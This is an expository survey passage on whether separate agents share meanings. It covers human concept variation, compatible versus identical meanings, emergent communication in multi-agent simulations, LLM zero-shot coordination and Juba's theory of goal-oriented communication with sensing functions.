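Their estimate of the number of concepts doesn't depend on that figure. They grouped participants with a statistical model that favours few groups and similar answers within each group. The model allowed for as much noise as the repeated questions had revealed, so that inconsistent answers would not be counted as different concepts. With up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. They then used a method from ecology that estimates how many species a survey missed from the number seen only once or a few times.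 They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. Some of these may be very rare, so the chance that two random people belong to the same group is more informative. It was 14 to 70 per cent for an animal and 13 to 33 per cent for a politician.

Participants greatly overestimated how many people agreed with them. When the true share was anywhere from zero to about 80 per cent, they expected roughly two thirds to give the same answer. Even when almost nobody agreed with them, most participants believed they were in the majority. People who expect agreement have little reason to ask what the other person means.

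People whose concepts differ can still refer to the same things. The participants who judged Abraham Lincoln differently were all thinking of the same president. Someone who finds a penguin more like a chicken may be thinking of birds, and someone who chooses the whale may be thinking of swimming, but both would point to the same penguins at the zoo. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart, and the model found similar numbers of groups. Participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that this disagreement may be about the meaning of "graceful".

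Naming tasks give better evidence that reference varies. Kabbach and Herbelot cite William Labov's finding that people differ over whether to call a vessel a cup, mug, bowl or vase as its width, depth, contents or handle changes. They also cite a study of names for computer functions, in which agreement on the right word was only 7 to 18 per cent. An interface that relied on users to guess its commands would have been almost unusable. Unlike the differences over penguins, which are just as real, these do harm because the disputed cases actually come up.

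### Similar meanings

If people rarely mean exactly the same thing, communication may require only that their meanings be similar. This view fits the evidence of variation and allows understanding to come in degrees. The philosophers Fodor and Lepore (1999) argued in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that similarity could not replace identity, and that nobody knew how to measure similarity.

Unlike identical things, similar things are alike in only some respects, and it can matter which. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without, and tigers rely on this to hunt. Also, if A is similar to B and B is similar to C, A need not be similar to C. In an example from Fodor and Lepore, cats resemble leopards because both are felines, and leopards resemble explosions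 because both are dangerous, but cats do not resemble explosions. A message that changes only slightly each time someone passes it on can therefore end up far from what the first sender meant.

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a geometrical measure of similarity between concepts. He placed concepts in a space whose dimensions are features, so that similar concepts lie close together. A space for faces might have one dimension for the width of the nose. Fodor and Lepore objected that the measure depends on the choice of dimensions. If the space uses body weight instead of nose width, distances no longer predict which faces look alike. They also asked how to compare people whose spaces have different dimensions. Two people might have the same concept of Nebraska, except that one believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The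 geometry does not determine how much less similar this makes their concepts.

Churchland answered with a method for comparing neural networks that have different numbers of units. It compares the distances between each network's responses instead of comparing individual units. For example, if one network responds to cats and dogs in nearly the same way but to cars quite differently, the method checks whether the other network does too. Fodor and Lepore replied that this compares the states of networks or brains, and that someone would still have to show that similar states have similar contents.

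A measure based only on distances can miss a serious misalignment. If a delivery robot has "left" and "right" swapped, every distance on its mirror-image map is the same as on the dispatcher's, so such a measure would rate the two maps as perfectly alike. A low similarity score, on the other hand, may be harmless. Kabbach and Herbelot adapt an example in which one person has only ever met lapdogs and another only large working dogs. The two can talk about having a shelter dog at home without any problem, but the difference would matter if one offered to look after the other's dog in a small flat.

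### Compatible meanings

To make the requirement of acceptable actions exact, let T be the set of situations that the task can present, and let A(s) be the set of acceptable actions in situation s. The interpretations of a signal m are compatible for T if, whenever the sender would send m, the receiver's action on it is acceptable:

ρ(m, s) ∈ A(s) for every s in T in which the sender would send m.

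Here ρ(m, s) is what the receiver does when it gets m in situation s. This action depends on s only through what the receiver can observe for itself.

Suppose a manager tells an LLM agent to "flag high-risk cases", and each case has a risk score between 0 and 1. The manager means cases that score 0.5 or more, but the agent flags only those that score 0.7 or more. If the scores are spread evenly, they disagree on the 20 per cent of cases that score at least 0.5 but below 0.7. Since the manager wants half of all cases flagged, the agent misses two out of every five cases it should flag.

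If the task contains only scores below 0.3 or above 0.9, the manager and the agent treat every case alike. Their thresholds are still 0.5 and 0.7, but their meanings are now compatible. The share of cases they treat differently is F(0.7) − F(0.5), where F(x) is the share of cases that score below x. This share would rise to 100 per cent if another office began to send only its borderline cases, with scores from 0.5 up to just below 0.7, even though neither had changed what they meant.

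Compatibility also depends on which mistakes matter. A manager who cares only about missed cases would accept an agent with a threshold of 0.3, because it flags every case the manager wants flagged, plus some others. If they exchanged thresholds, the agent would miss some of the cases the manager wants. So compatibility, unlike identity, can hold in only one direction.

The best argument for requiring meanings to match only as closely as the task demands is that the task determines which differences matter. An agency that books after-dinner speakers could safely count people in a permanent coma as dead, since it would not book them either way, but an undertaker has to distinguish the two. The standard also covers Locke's case, in which a violet looks to one person the way a marigold looks to another, and it allows for successful misunderstandings, in which agents earn full reward although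 they interpret the signals differently.

The main difficulty with requiring only compatible meanings is that meanings compatible in one task may not be compatible in the next. Suppose a manager counts cases scoring above 0.5 as high-risk, while an agent counts only those above 0.7. If the agent is told to flag high-risk cases, and staff look at those between 0.5 and 0.7 anyway, the manager doesn't mind the difference and the two readings are compatible. But if the next instruction is "approve every case that is not high-risk", the agent will approve a case scoring 0.6 that the manager would have stopped. Fodor and Lepore insist that a theory of meaning must explain how words contribute to the phrases they appear in. This requires a word to contribute the same thing each time, which compatibility in one instruction does not ensure.

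The standard can also be too easy to meet, because any two meanings are compatible if every action is acceptable. So someone has to specify the situations and the acceptable actions, and may not know them all in advance. Agents therefore have a reason to align their meanings more closely than their present task requires, especially if they expect to use the same words for other things.

### An experiment with word vectors

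Kabbach and Herbelot investigated whether separately formed sets of meanings can be compatible without being the same. They simulated speakers with word-vector models, which represent each word by a list of numbers calculated from the words that occur near it. They built each model from a different collection of texts, so they knew exactly which texts each simulated speaker had been exposed to. For one pair, they used 17 million words of American speech and writing for one model and 19 million words of Wikipedia for the other. For another pair, they used research papers in computational linguistics and a Wikipedia sample of about the same size.

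For each collection, Kabbach and Herbelot counted how often words appeared within two words of each other, giving more weight to pairs that occurred together more often than chance would predict. They then split the table of counts into thousands of components, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. Researchers normally keep the first few hundred, but they selected the components that best reproduced people's ratings of how similar or related pairs of words are. This selection represented speakers adjusting their meanings to a conversation. For the model built from the research papers, the correlation with one set of ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.51.

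The fit between two whole models was measured by rotating and rescaling one until its words lay as close as possible to the other's, then calculating the remaining error. Models that matched human ratings better did not fit each other better. The error was smallest for the first 250 components, which capture general patterns of English, but many of the components that improved the match with human ratings came much later.

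Kabbach and Herbelot also found that two models fitted well when their components correlated strongly and, less expectedly, when they hardly correlated at all. The error peaked at intermediate correlations. They call the good fit at high correlation "agreement" and the good fit at low correlation "compatibility", with conflict in between. They conclude that communication is better understood as avoiding conflict than as maximising agreement.

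This compatibility came from words that only one of the collections contained. In the first pair, the Wikipedia sample lacked 36 per cent of the American vocabulary and the American texts lacked 62 per cent of the Wikipedia vocabulary, though these words made up only 2 to 3 per cent of the running text. When the researchers removed them before splitting up the tables, the compatibility almost disappeared. They infer that speakers can be compatible because of what is unique in their experience.

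The experiment is weak support for that conclusion because the models exchanged no messages and had no task. A small error after rotation does not show that they are compatible in the sense of producing acceptable actions. The error may also be small because components built around words that only one collection contains could give the shared words values close to zero, and two sets of such values differ little whatever they represent. Kabbach and Herbelot recognise that the effect could be an artefact of their method, but suspect that human concepts form in a similar way. The experiment is more convincing as evidence that how well agents agree on particular judgements can differ from how well their whole systems of meaning fit together.

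### Why separate agents' meanings often line up

Strangers who speak the same language usually understand each other, which needs explaining if their meanings can vary so much. An account called interoperable semantics starts from the fact that children can often use a word correctly after hearing it only once or a few times. If what a child sees at one moment amounts to a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible views. A child who considered every way of dividing these views into cows and everything else would have to be told whether each one showed a cow, which would take more lessons than there are atoms in the known universe. Children must therefore choose from a much smaller set of candidate meanings. According to this account, they notice clusters of similar things, such as cows, before they hear the word, and then only have to learn which cluster it names.

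Different learners should find nearly the same clusters if they expect the same observations and each learner's clusters meet two conditions, at least roughly:

- The cluster explains why features occur together. Once we know that an animal is a cow, its horns tell us nothing more about its hooves.
- No single feature is indispensable. We can still recognise a cow if a hedge hides its legs.

Suppose Alice and Bob have each sorted animals into clusters. Within each of Bob's clusters, the animals' features vary independently, so we can imagine changing an animal's features one at a time. No single change can move the animal to a different cluster of Alice's, because she can identify its cluster without any one feature. Changing all the features in turn therefore cannot move it either. So Bob's cluster determines Alice's, and the same argument shows that Alice's determines Bob's.

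In a small demonstration, a clustering program sorted about 150 iris flowers twice, using four measurements of each flower and a different random starting point each time. The cluster labels from each run carried about 1.57 bits of information, nearly as much as a choice among three equally common clusters. Knowing a flower's label in one run left only about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other.

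However, both runs used the same flowers and the same measurements. Learners who attend to different features might find different clusters, and the account does not yet explain why they would attend to the same ones. People may also divide up the world in ways they can share partly because they have always had to talk about it. If so, an agent that learned alone might form concepts that are useless to anyone else.

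The account also works better for "cow" than for "high-risk". Evenly spread risk scores form no clusters, so nothing in the data leads two agents to choose the same threshold. If all the scores lie below 0.3 or above 0.9, there are two obvious clusters, and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 separate them equally well.

### Whether trained networks converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the idea by describing images, text and brain activity as projections of the same underlying world. If the hypothesis is right, artificial agents might develop similar internal meanings without communicating.

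Huh and colleagues compared a vision network with language models on 1,024 captioned images. For each image and its caption, they listed the ten images that the vision network placed nearest to the image and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption. They then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared on both lists. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

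Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more data. For one vision network and one language model, the overlap was 13.5 per cent on the original 1,024 pairs but only 0.8 per cent, still well above chance, when they searched 15 million. In a small collection, two networks can share a nearest neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. In a large one, the vision network's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Two vision networks, or two language models, still overlapped by 35 to 62 per cent in the larger collections. When the researchers set each list of neighbours to one per cent of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable too. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details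 differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer become more similar to vision networks as they improve on reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Even so, vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

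*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers evidence for convergence in what representations do. It looks at the direction in a network's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce a given word or recognise a given class of object. A single rotation largely maps these directions from language models to vision models. The researchers also took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. This changed the object the model named there. The result is better evidence that the representations play similar roles than a list of neighbours is, though the second model had also learned from text.

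Others doubt how much the similarity scores mean. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected the scores for the effects of network size. Koepke and colleagues say this removed most of the evidence for overall convergence but left the overlap between neighbours. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The trained models scored 0.612 on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scaling, while untrained models with random settings scored 0.864. Much of the similarity may therefore come from a common design. The trained models were most alike in how they processed input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

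*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers lack a criterion for what a representation is about, and so may mistake a spurious correlation for shared content. Fodor and Lepore made much the same objection to Churchland.

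Shared broad categories would help two agents agree that a picture shows a car. They would help less with a borderline risk score, where the finer arrangement of the agents' representations matters. However, representations do not always need to converge. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike even though their internal representations were misaligned.

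## Coordination that succeeds despite mismatched interpretations

Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Successful Misunderstandings* that two agents can earn full reward while interpreting every signal in opposite ways. Successful coordination therefore doesn't prove that agents understand each other. Researchers often infer understanding from performance because they cannot read the agents' internal meanings. People usually judge whether others have understood them in the same way. Someone who asks for the salt and gets it assumes that the other person knows what "salt" means.

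### An experiment with separate environments

Kondylidis and colleagues used simulated agents in a signalling game. The sender sees a light that is either red or green and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the light, and opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one right action, and both agents gain a point if the receiver chooses it and lose a point if not. Nobody tells them which action goes with which colour, and the sender never sees what the receiver did, so they share only the signal and the reward. The researchers chose this extreme case to represent partners who perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines.

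Each agent both sends and responds to signals, and learns by trial and error. For each signal, it tallies the reward it has earned by sending the signal for each colour and, separately, by responding to the signal with each action. It tends to repeat choices that have earned rewards. If none of its signals suits a colour, it invents a new signal, and it forgets any signal it has not used in its last 20 episodes.

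Each run began with 10,000 episodes. The researchers then changed who could talk to whom and continued for another 10,000. They ran each version 1,000 times. Besides the reward, they recorded how often the sender's intent was met, meaning that the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal.

| First phase | Reward | Intent met | Change | Final reward | Final intent met |
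|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three agents, all pairs talk | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents, one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | That pair may talk too | 0.71 | 69% |

The 49 per cent is an average over very different runs. In some pairs the receiver always did what the sender would have done, and in others it never did. Kondylidis and colleagues put each group at 40 per cent of the runs, though the standard deviation they report, 0.49, suggests that both were closer to half. The way the agents learn should produce an even split. When agent A sends to agent B, they update A's tally for sending and B's tally for responding. When B sends to A, they update the other two. The pair therefore develops a separate code for each direction, and the two codes have an even chance of agreeing.

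### A mismatched pair

Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it, and the agents use the signals "ka" and "mo". Agent A sends "ka" for red and "mo" for green, but closes the switch on receiving "ka" and opens it on receiving "mo". Agent B does the reverse, both when sending and when receiving. Four kinds of episode are possible.

| Sender | Light | Signal | Receiver's action | What the sender would have done |
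|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | ka | B opens | close |
| A | green | mo | B closes | open |
| B | red | mo | A opens | close |
| B | green | ka | A closes | open |

The receiver always acts correctly, but the sender would always respond incorrectly to its own signal. If the sender were paired with a copy of itself, the pair would always fail.

A newcomer, C, receives "ka" from A when the light is red and from B when the light is green. These agents ignore who is speaking, so any response C gives to "ka" will be wrong for one of them. C has the same problem as a sender, because A and B respond to "ka" in opposite ways. It can avoid part of the problem by inventing signals that A and B don't yet use, which may be why these populations ended with 2.75 signals on average when two would have been enough. The pairs that already shared their interpretations took in the newcomer and returned to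 full reward. If these pairs made up half of the runs, the other half must have averaged a reward of only about 0.6.

### Why a third agent helps

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations require at least three agents, and that every agent must be able to interact with every other. They base this on the experiments, including versions with three states or with unequal rewards. One can also derive a similar result, with a weaker condition on who talks to whom, from four assumptions:

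- each state has one right action, and no two states have the same one;
- all agents use the same set of signals, one for each state;
- an agent follows the same rules whoever its partner is;
- every pair that talks succeeds every time, in both roles.

As in the lantern game, let σ<sub>i</sub> be agent i's sending rule and ρ<sub>j</sub> agent j's receiving rule, and let f(s) be the right action in state s. When i sends to j, perfect success means that

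ρ<sub>j</sub>(σ<sub>i</sub>(s)) = f(s) for every state s.

Since i has a different signal for each state, its sending rule can be run backwards, from signals to states:

ρ<sub>j</sub>(m) = f(σ<sub>i</sub><sup>−1</sup>(m)) for every signal m.

So j's receiving rule is the inverse of i's sending rule, apart from the translation of states into actions. If j also succeeds with agent k, the same equation holds with σ<sub>k</sub> in place of σ<sub>i</sub>, so σ<sub>i</sub> = σ<sub>k</sub>, and all of an agent's partners must use the same sending rule.

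With only two agents, A and B, each has a single partner, so they don't need to use the same sending rule. With three agents who all talk to each other, A and B must send alike because both talk to C, and B and C must send alike because both talk to A. All three therefore share a sending rule, and their receiving rules must match it.

In larger groups, two agents must use the same sending convention whenever an even number of links leads from one to the other. In a ring of five agents who talk only to their neighbours, steps of two from agent 1 lead to 3, 5, 2 and 4, so all five must share one convention. In a ring of four, steps of two from agent 1 lead only to 3 and back, so 1 and 3 can share one convention while 2 and 4 share another. In general, a connected group must share a convention unless it splits into two sets, with the members of each talking only to members of the other. An example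 of such a split is a market in which buyers exchange messages only with sellers, and sellers only with buyers.

Three is therefore the smallest number of agents that guarantees a shared convention, as Kondylidis and colleagues say, but not everyone has to talk to everyone, and their own practical proposal doesn't require it. They propose a "misunderstanding detection" team of three agents who all interact successfully, and they hold that anyone else who succeeds with one of the three shares the team's interpretations. This follows from the derivation, provided that the outsider succeeds in both roles.

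The derivation also predicts roughly how badly the agents do when the researchers lift a restriction on which agents can talk. If one pair out of three is kept apart, the two agents in it must send alike, but the agent between them may have the opposite convention. Then the separated pair will fail every time they talk. Two pairs gain a point and one loses a point, for an average reward of 1/3. If this happens in half of the runs and the other half are perfect, the overall average is 2/3, or 0.67. Kondylidis and colleagues measured 0.69 over the first 100 episodes and 0.71 at the end. For four agents in two groups of two, the prediction is again 0.67, and they measured 0.68. Members of the same group used signals more similarly than the population as a whole did, even before they had talked to each other.

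The assumption of one signal per state matters because, with more signals than states, three agents could each keep their own words and learn everyone else's, like a Dane, a Swede and a Norwegian who each speak their own language to the others. They would not need to speak alike, as long as they did not use one word in conflicting senses. The simulated agents tend to forget unused signals, which makes this less likely.

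### The same effect in neural networks

Neural networks trained to communicate show a similar change when a group grows from two agents to three. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, gave each of two networks half of an image and had them exchange messages before choosing one of ten captions. The two did well together, but when either was paired with itself, its success rate fell to 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. In communities of three to ten, networks did no worse when paired with themselves than with others. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019) also reports pairs of agents that could not fully interpret their own messages.

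*From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in a more demanding game. Two agents move around a small grid containing two items. Each can see the value of only one item, and they must pick up the more valuable one at the same moment. At every step they exchange one of four symbols. Two agents trained together succeeded in 98.7 per cent of games, but each succeeded in only 6.5 per cent when paired with a copy of itself. When three agents were trained together, success with copies was 94.4 per cent. Two agents also succeeded with copies if they had practised with them during training. This fits the derivation, because an agent that practises with a copy is one of its own partners and so must use the symbols as its other partners do.

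Even the three agents' languages were only partly alike, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 1 means identical messages, so the agents evidently had more than one way to say the same thing. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues offer a theorem that allows for such differences. If agent k does well with both i and j, then the languages of i and j must be at least as similar as k's success requires. The theorem follows almost immediately from how they define the required similarity, and it guarantees little if k can understand very different languages.

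Their experiment with a ring of 15 agents suggests that long loops can't be relied on to produce a single convention. Because 15 is odd, perfect success with one signal per state would force all the agents to share a convention. But some agents who had trained only with their two neighbours sent messages more like those of an agent they had never met than those of a neighbour. Small differences between neighbours can presumably add up around a long ring, whereas a group of three leaves little room for them.

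### Picking an item and reconstructing it

Two agents may also agree perfectly on a code that groups things arbitrarily. Researchers who train networks to communicate mostly use one of two tasks. In discrimination, the receiver gets a message and a set of candidates, and picks the item the sender saw. In reconstruction, the receiver gets only the message and has to produce the item itself. Its error is the squared distance between its answer and the original. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues proved in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) that messages with no consistent meaning can be an optimal solution to discrimination but not to reconstruction.

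There are usually fewer messages than items, so a message has to stand for several items. Ben Zion and colleagues call a code semantically consistent if two items that share a message are, on average, closer together than two items drawn at random:

E[‖x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>‖² | same message] < E[‖x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>‖²].

In their counterexample, the items are the whole numbers from −6 to 6, excluding zero, all equally likely. The sender has six messages and uses message 1 for both 1 and −1, message 2 for 2 and −2, and so on. If the receiver gets message 3 and has to choose between −3 and 5, it correctly picks −3. It has to guess only if the wrong candidate also belongs to message 3, which happens one time in six, so it is right 11 times out of 12.

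Any other code that gives two numbers to each message does equally well, even if someone draws the pairs out of a hat. With two candidates, the sender's code is optimal if it minimises

Σ P(m)², summed over all messages m,

where P(m) is the probability that the sender uses message m. This sum is smallest when all messages are equally common. What the messages stand for does not enter into it.

In reconstruction, the receiver's best answer is the average of the numbers the message stands for. With the code above, that average is always zero, so the average squared error is 91/6, or about 15.2, the same as without any message. If the sender instead pairs neighbours, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the receiver can answer 1.5 or 3.5, and the squared error is 0.25. In general, the average squared error is the variance that remains among items with the same message, so minimising it brings those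 items as close together as possible.

Both results assume that the receiver can learn any rule and that distance between items reflects difference in meaning. The reconstruction theorem also requires that the sender have at least one consistent code available, and its proof allows the average as an answer even when no item has that value. The discrimination result applies when the wrong candidates are a random sample. If they always come from a different category than the right one, the best codes tend to use each message for items of a single category, which can restore consistency.

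The theorems are about optimal codes, and training may not find the least consistent of them. In an experiment with pictures of coloured shapes, agents trained on discrimination picked the right picture out of 41 in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents trained on reconstruction. For the agents trained on discrimination, the variance among pictures that shared a message was 18 per cent lower than if the messages had been assigned at random, compared with 48 per cent lower for those trained on reconstruction. So the agents that were better at picking pictures had less consistent messages, though not meaningless ones. With handwritten digits, the agents trained on reconstruction did better on both measures.

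Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* that as two agents learned to tell photographs apart, their internal representations of the photographs became more like each other's but less like the input. The paper also recounts an earlier experiment in which agents trained on real pictures could communicate successfully about random noise. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the input prevented the problem without making the agents less successful.

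### New partners as a test

An agent's success with its usual partner may depend on habits only the two share. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) tests for this by pairing agents trained in separate runs, a method called cross-play. Agents that fail with partners trained by the same method are unlikely to do better with people.

Whether a new partner exposes a mismatch depends on which partner is chosen. If buyers talk only to sellers, replacing one buyer with another will not expose it, because all buyers send messages in the same way. The mismatch appears only when two buyers talk to each other. Mismatches can also exist between separate groups, since two groups of three can each develop a shared convention that is the opposite of the other group's.

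One remedy is to use signals that depend less on convention. In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) trained separate groups of networks to communicate about pictures by drawing lines, then paired networks from different groups. Networks from larger groups understood strangers better. In larger groups, individual networks' drawings varied more, but the groups differed less from one another and the drawings looked more like the pictures.

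LLM agents start with a great deal of shared language, but this does not always give them a shared convention. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a lamp on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If they have not agreed on what the lamp means, using it earns zero on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the lamp on for a cat, and did well when its partner was another copy of itself. GPT-5.2 treated a lit lamp as the natural signal for a dog. A model can therefore coordinate with a copy of itself, which A and B would have failed to do, and still misunderstand other models.

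Hayler and colleagues got mixed results with newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving both agents the same general principles of coordination beforehand led them to choose the safe 5 points.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents write their strategies as programs and improve them through self-play. The agents achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners on two standard benchmarks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, they also did better than earlier methods when paired with an unfamiliar bot, after the researchers described human players' conventions to them in plain language.

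Similar wording is weaker evidence of shared meaning than successful communication with an unfamiliar partner. When people repeatedly describe pictures to the same partner, they gradually settle on shorter descriptions particular to that pair. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) found that LLM agents that can process images did not do this. The agents succeeded and used nearly the same words from the start, and both success and word overlap remained high when the comparison removed the partners' shared history. The overlap probably reflects similar training more than anything the agents worked out together.

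### Whether anything is missing if the task succeeds

One could object that a pair who always succeed lack nothing, since their meanings are compatible and Juba's theory, which ties meaning to goals, requires no more. One could even deny that A and B misunderstand each other. Each responds correctly to the other's signals, so perhaps they have two codes, like a couple who each speak their own language and understand the other's. The researchers' measure counts this as a misunderstanding because it treats what an agent would do on receiving a signal as what the agent means by it. Their simple agents have no other intentions to examine.

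This objection is correct for a pair who will never talk to anyone else or use their signals for anything but the switch. The failures with new partners show what happens when agents do talk to others. And an agent uses the signals for more than the switch as soon as it tries to learn about the world from a successful exchange.

Suppose A sees a red light, sends "ka" and gains a point. If A assumes that B responds to "ka" as A would, it will conclude that B closed the switch, and that closing is right when the light is red. In fact, B opened it. A's experience as a receiver seems to confirm the error. When A receives "ka", closes the switch and gains a point, it will infer that the light was red, because A sends "ka" when it sees red, but the light was actually green.

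The simulated agents do not draw such conclusions, but Kondylidis and colleagues worked out what would follow if they did. People and LLM agents often do draw conclusions from what a partner seems to have meant. An agent that did so here would choose wrongly every time if it later had to operate the switch alone, with the light in view. Comparing conclusions with B would not reveal the error, because B would infer the same false rule.

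## Detecting misunderstanding by checking progress towards a goal

The simulated agents with the light and the switch learned after every attempt whether it had worked, because the experimenters awarded or deducted a point. Outside such experiments, agents usually have to find this out for themselves. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) examines what an agent can achieve if it can tell whether it is making progress but shares no language with the agent whose help it needs. It can often succeed by trial and error, though sometimes very slowly.

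### Users, servers and referees

The theory has two communicating parties, a user with a goal and a server that may be able to help. Either can be a person or a machine. In the standard example, the user is a computer and the server is a printer. The environment represents everything else. In this example, it gives the user a document and receives the printed page. In each round, the user, server and environment each follow a strategy that takes their current state and the messages that have just arrived, and produces a new state and new messages.

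Goldreich and colleagues define a goal as a description of how the environment can behave, together with a rule, called the referee, that determines from the environment's states whether the user has succeeded. The user may never learn the result. Because the result depends on the environment, this definition of success does not assume that either party interprets the messages correctly.

They represent misunderstanding by a class of possible servers. The user knows that it faces one of them, but not which. In their smallest example, the environment gives the user a bit to print, 0 or 1. One printer prints the bit it receives, and the other prints the opposite bit. A user that knows which printer it has can send the bit unchanged or flip it first. Without that knowledge or any feedback, no strategy works with both printers, since they print opposite bits for the same message. If the user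 also learns from the environment whether the last bit was printed correctly, it can begin by sending bits unchanged and start flipping them when one comes out wrong.

A server is helpful if at least one user strategy achieves the goal with it. Both printers are helpful. A user strategy is universal for a class of servers if it achieves the goal with every server in the class. No strategy is universal for a class that contains an unhelpful server, such as a printer without ink, so the theory concerns classes of helpful servers.

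### Safety and viability

A sensing function takes everything the user has observed so far and outputs "yes" or "no". For finite goals, which the user achieves once and then stops, it needs two properties:

- **Safety:** if the output is "yes", the user has achieved the goal, except perhaps in very rare cases.
- **Viability:** some feasible user strategy reliably obtains a "yes" from the function.

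Let V be the function's output when the user stops and R the referee's verdict, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let μ be a very small probability. Safety requires that

P(V = 1 and R = 0) ≤ μ,

and viability requires a user strategy for which

P(V = 1) ≥ 1 − μ.

A function that always outputs "yes" is viable but unsafe, because a user that relied on it would stop after its first attempt even if the page was wrong. A function that always outputs "no" is safe, since it never reports a false success, but it isn't viable because the user would keep trying formats after the right page had come out.

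A good sensing function may still miss some successes. Juba describes a user who directs a warehouse robot and may not notice that a package has arrived because something blocks the view of the delivery point. This does no harm as long as the user can confirm the delivery, for example by clearing the view or having another robot report it.

A printer's message that a job is complete is often an unsafe sensing function. If the printer does not recognise the file's format, it may print the file's code as text and then report that the job is complete. The "completed" state in A2A has the same weakness. A safer sensing function for printing compares the printed page with the document.

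### The main theorem for finite goals

Juba's main theorem is that, for a given finite goal and class of servers, a universal user exists if and only if there is a sensing function that is safe and viable with every server in the class.

Such a function is enough because the user can list all possible strategies and try them. A strategy that does not suit the server may never finish, so the user runs each one for a limited time and later returns to the list with higher limits. The user stops when the sensing function outputs "yes". Viability ensures that some strategy eventually obtains this output, and safety ensures that the user has then succeeded.

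For the other direction, suppose that a universal user exists. Since the goal is finite, this user must stop at some point, and it must almost always have succeeded by then. The required function outputs "yes" when the universal user stops. It is safe because the user almost never stops without having succeeded, and it is viable because the universal user itself obtains "yes" with every server. This half of the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since the universal user's rule for stopping already serves as a test of whether it has finished.

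The theorem is still useful for showing that a design lacks something. The Internet Protocol (IP), which carries packets of data between computers, does not confirm that a packet has arrived. Juba wanted devices that could adapt on their own to a future packet format, and the theorem shows that IP alone does not give them enough information to do so. He proposed adding acknowledgements like those of TCP, a protocol that runs on top of IP, and a tag that the sender calculates from the contents of each packet. If the new format is simple enough, the tag will almost certainly not match when a device decodes a packet wrongly. Like a checksum, a matching tag shows only that the device has recovered the original bits. Juba did not test how well such a network would perform.

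Another theorem is that a sensing function that is safe with every helpful server is safe with every server, even one designed to deceive. Suppose that some deceptive server can make the function output "yes" when the user has failed. One can then build a hybrid server that behaves like the deceptive one when messages are short, but helps anyone who puts a long enough prefix before each message. The hybrid counts as helpful, because a user that knows about the prefix succeeds with it. But it still deceives a user that sends short messages, so the function is not safe with every helpful server. A user that wants to be ready for every possible misunderstanding therefore needs evidence of success that a deceptive server cannot fake.

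### Eight printer formats

Suppose a printer accepts one of eight formats, and the user can see whether the printed page is right. The user sends the document in one format after another until the right page appears. This wastes at most seven attempts, because after seven failures only one format remains. If all eight formats are equally likely, the user wastes 3.5 attempts on average.

Goldreich and colleagues advise starting with the strategy that the user thinks is most likely to work. If the user is 90 per cent sure of one of eight formats and considers the other seven equally likely, it will waste an average of only 0.4 attempts. If its first choice is wrong, it will still find the right format within eight attempts.

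### Delegated computation

The theory began with a harder case, in which the user cannot recognise a right answer. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagined that Alice, an extraterrestrial, contacts Bob by radio. Bob has a yes-or-no question that is too hard for his ordinary computer. Alice can answer it, but they have no common language. Even if Bob interprets her reply as "yes", he does not know whether he has interpreted it correctly.

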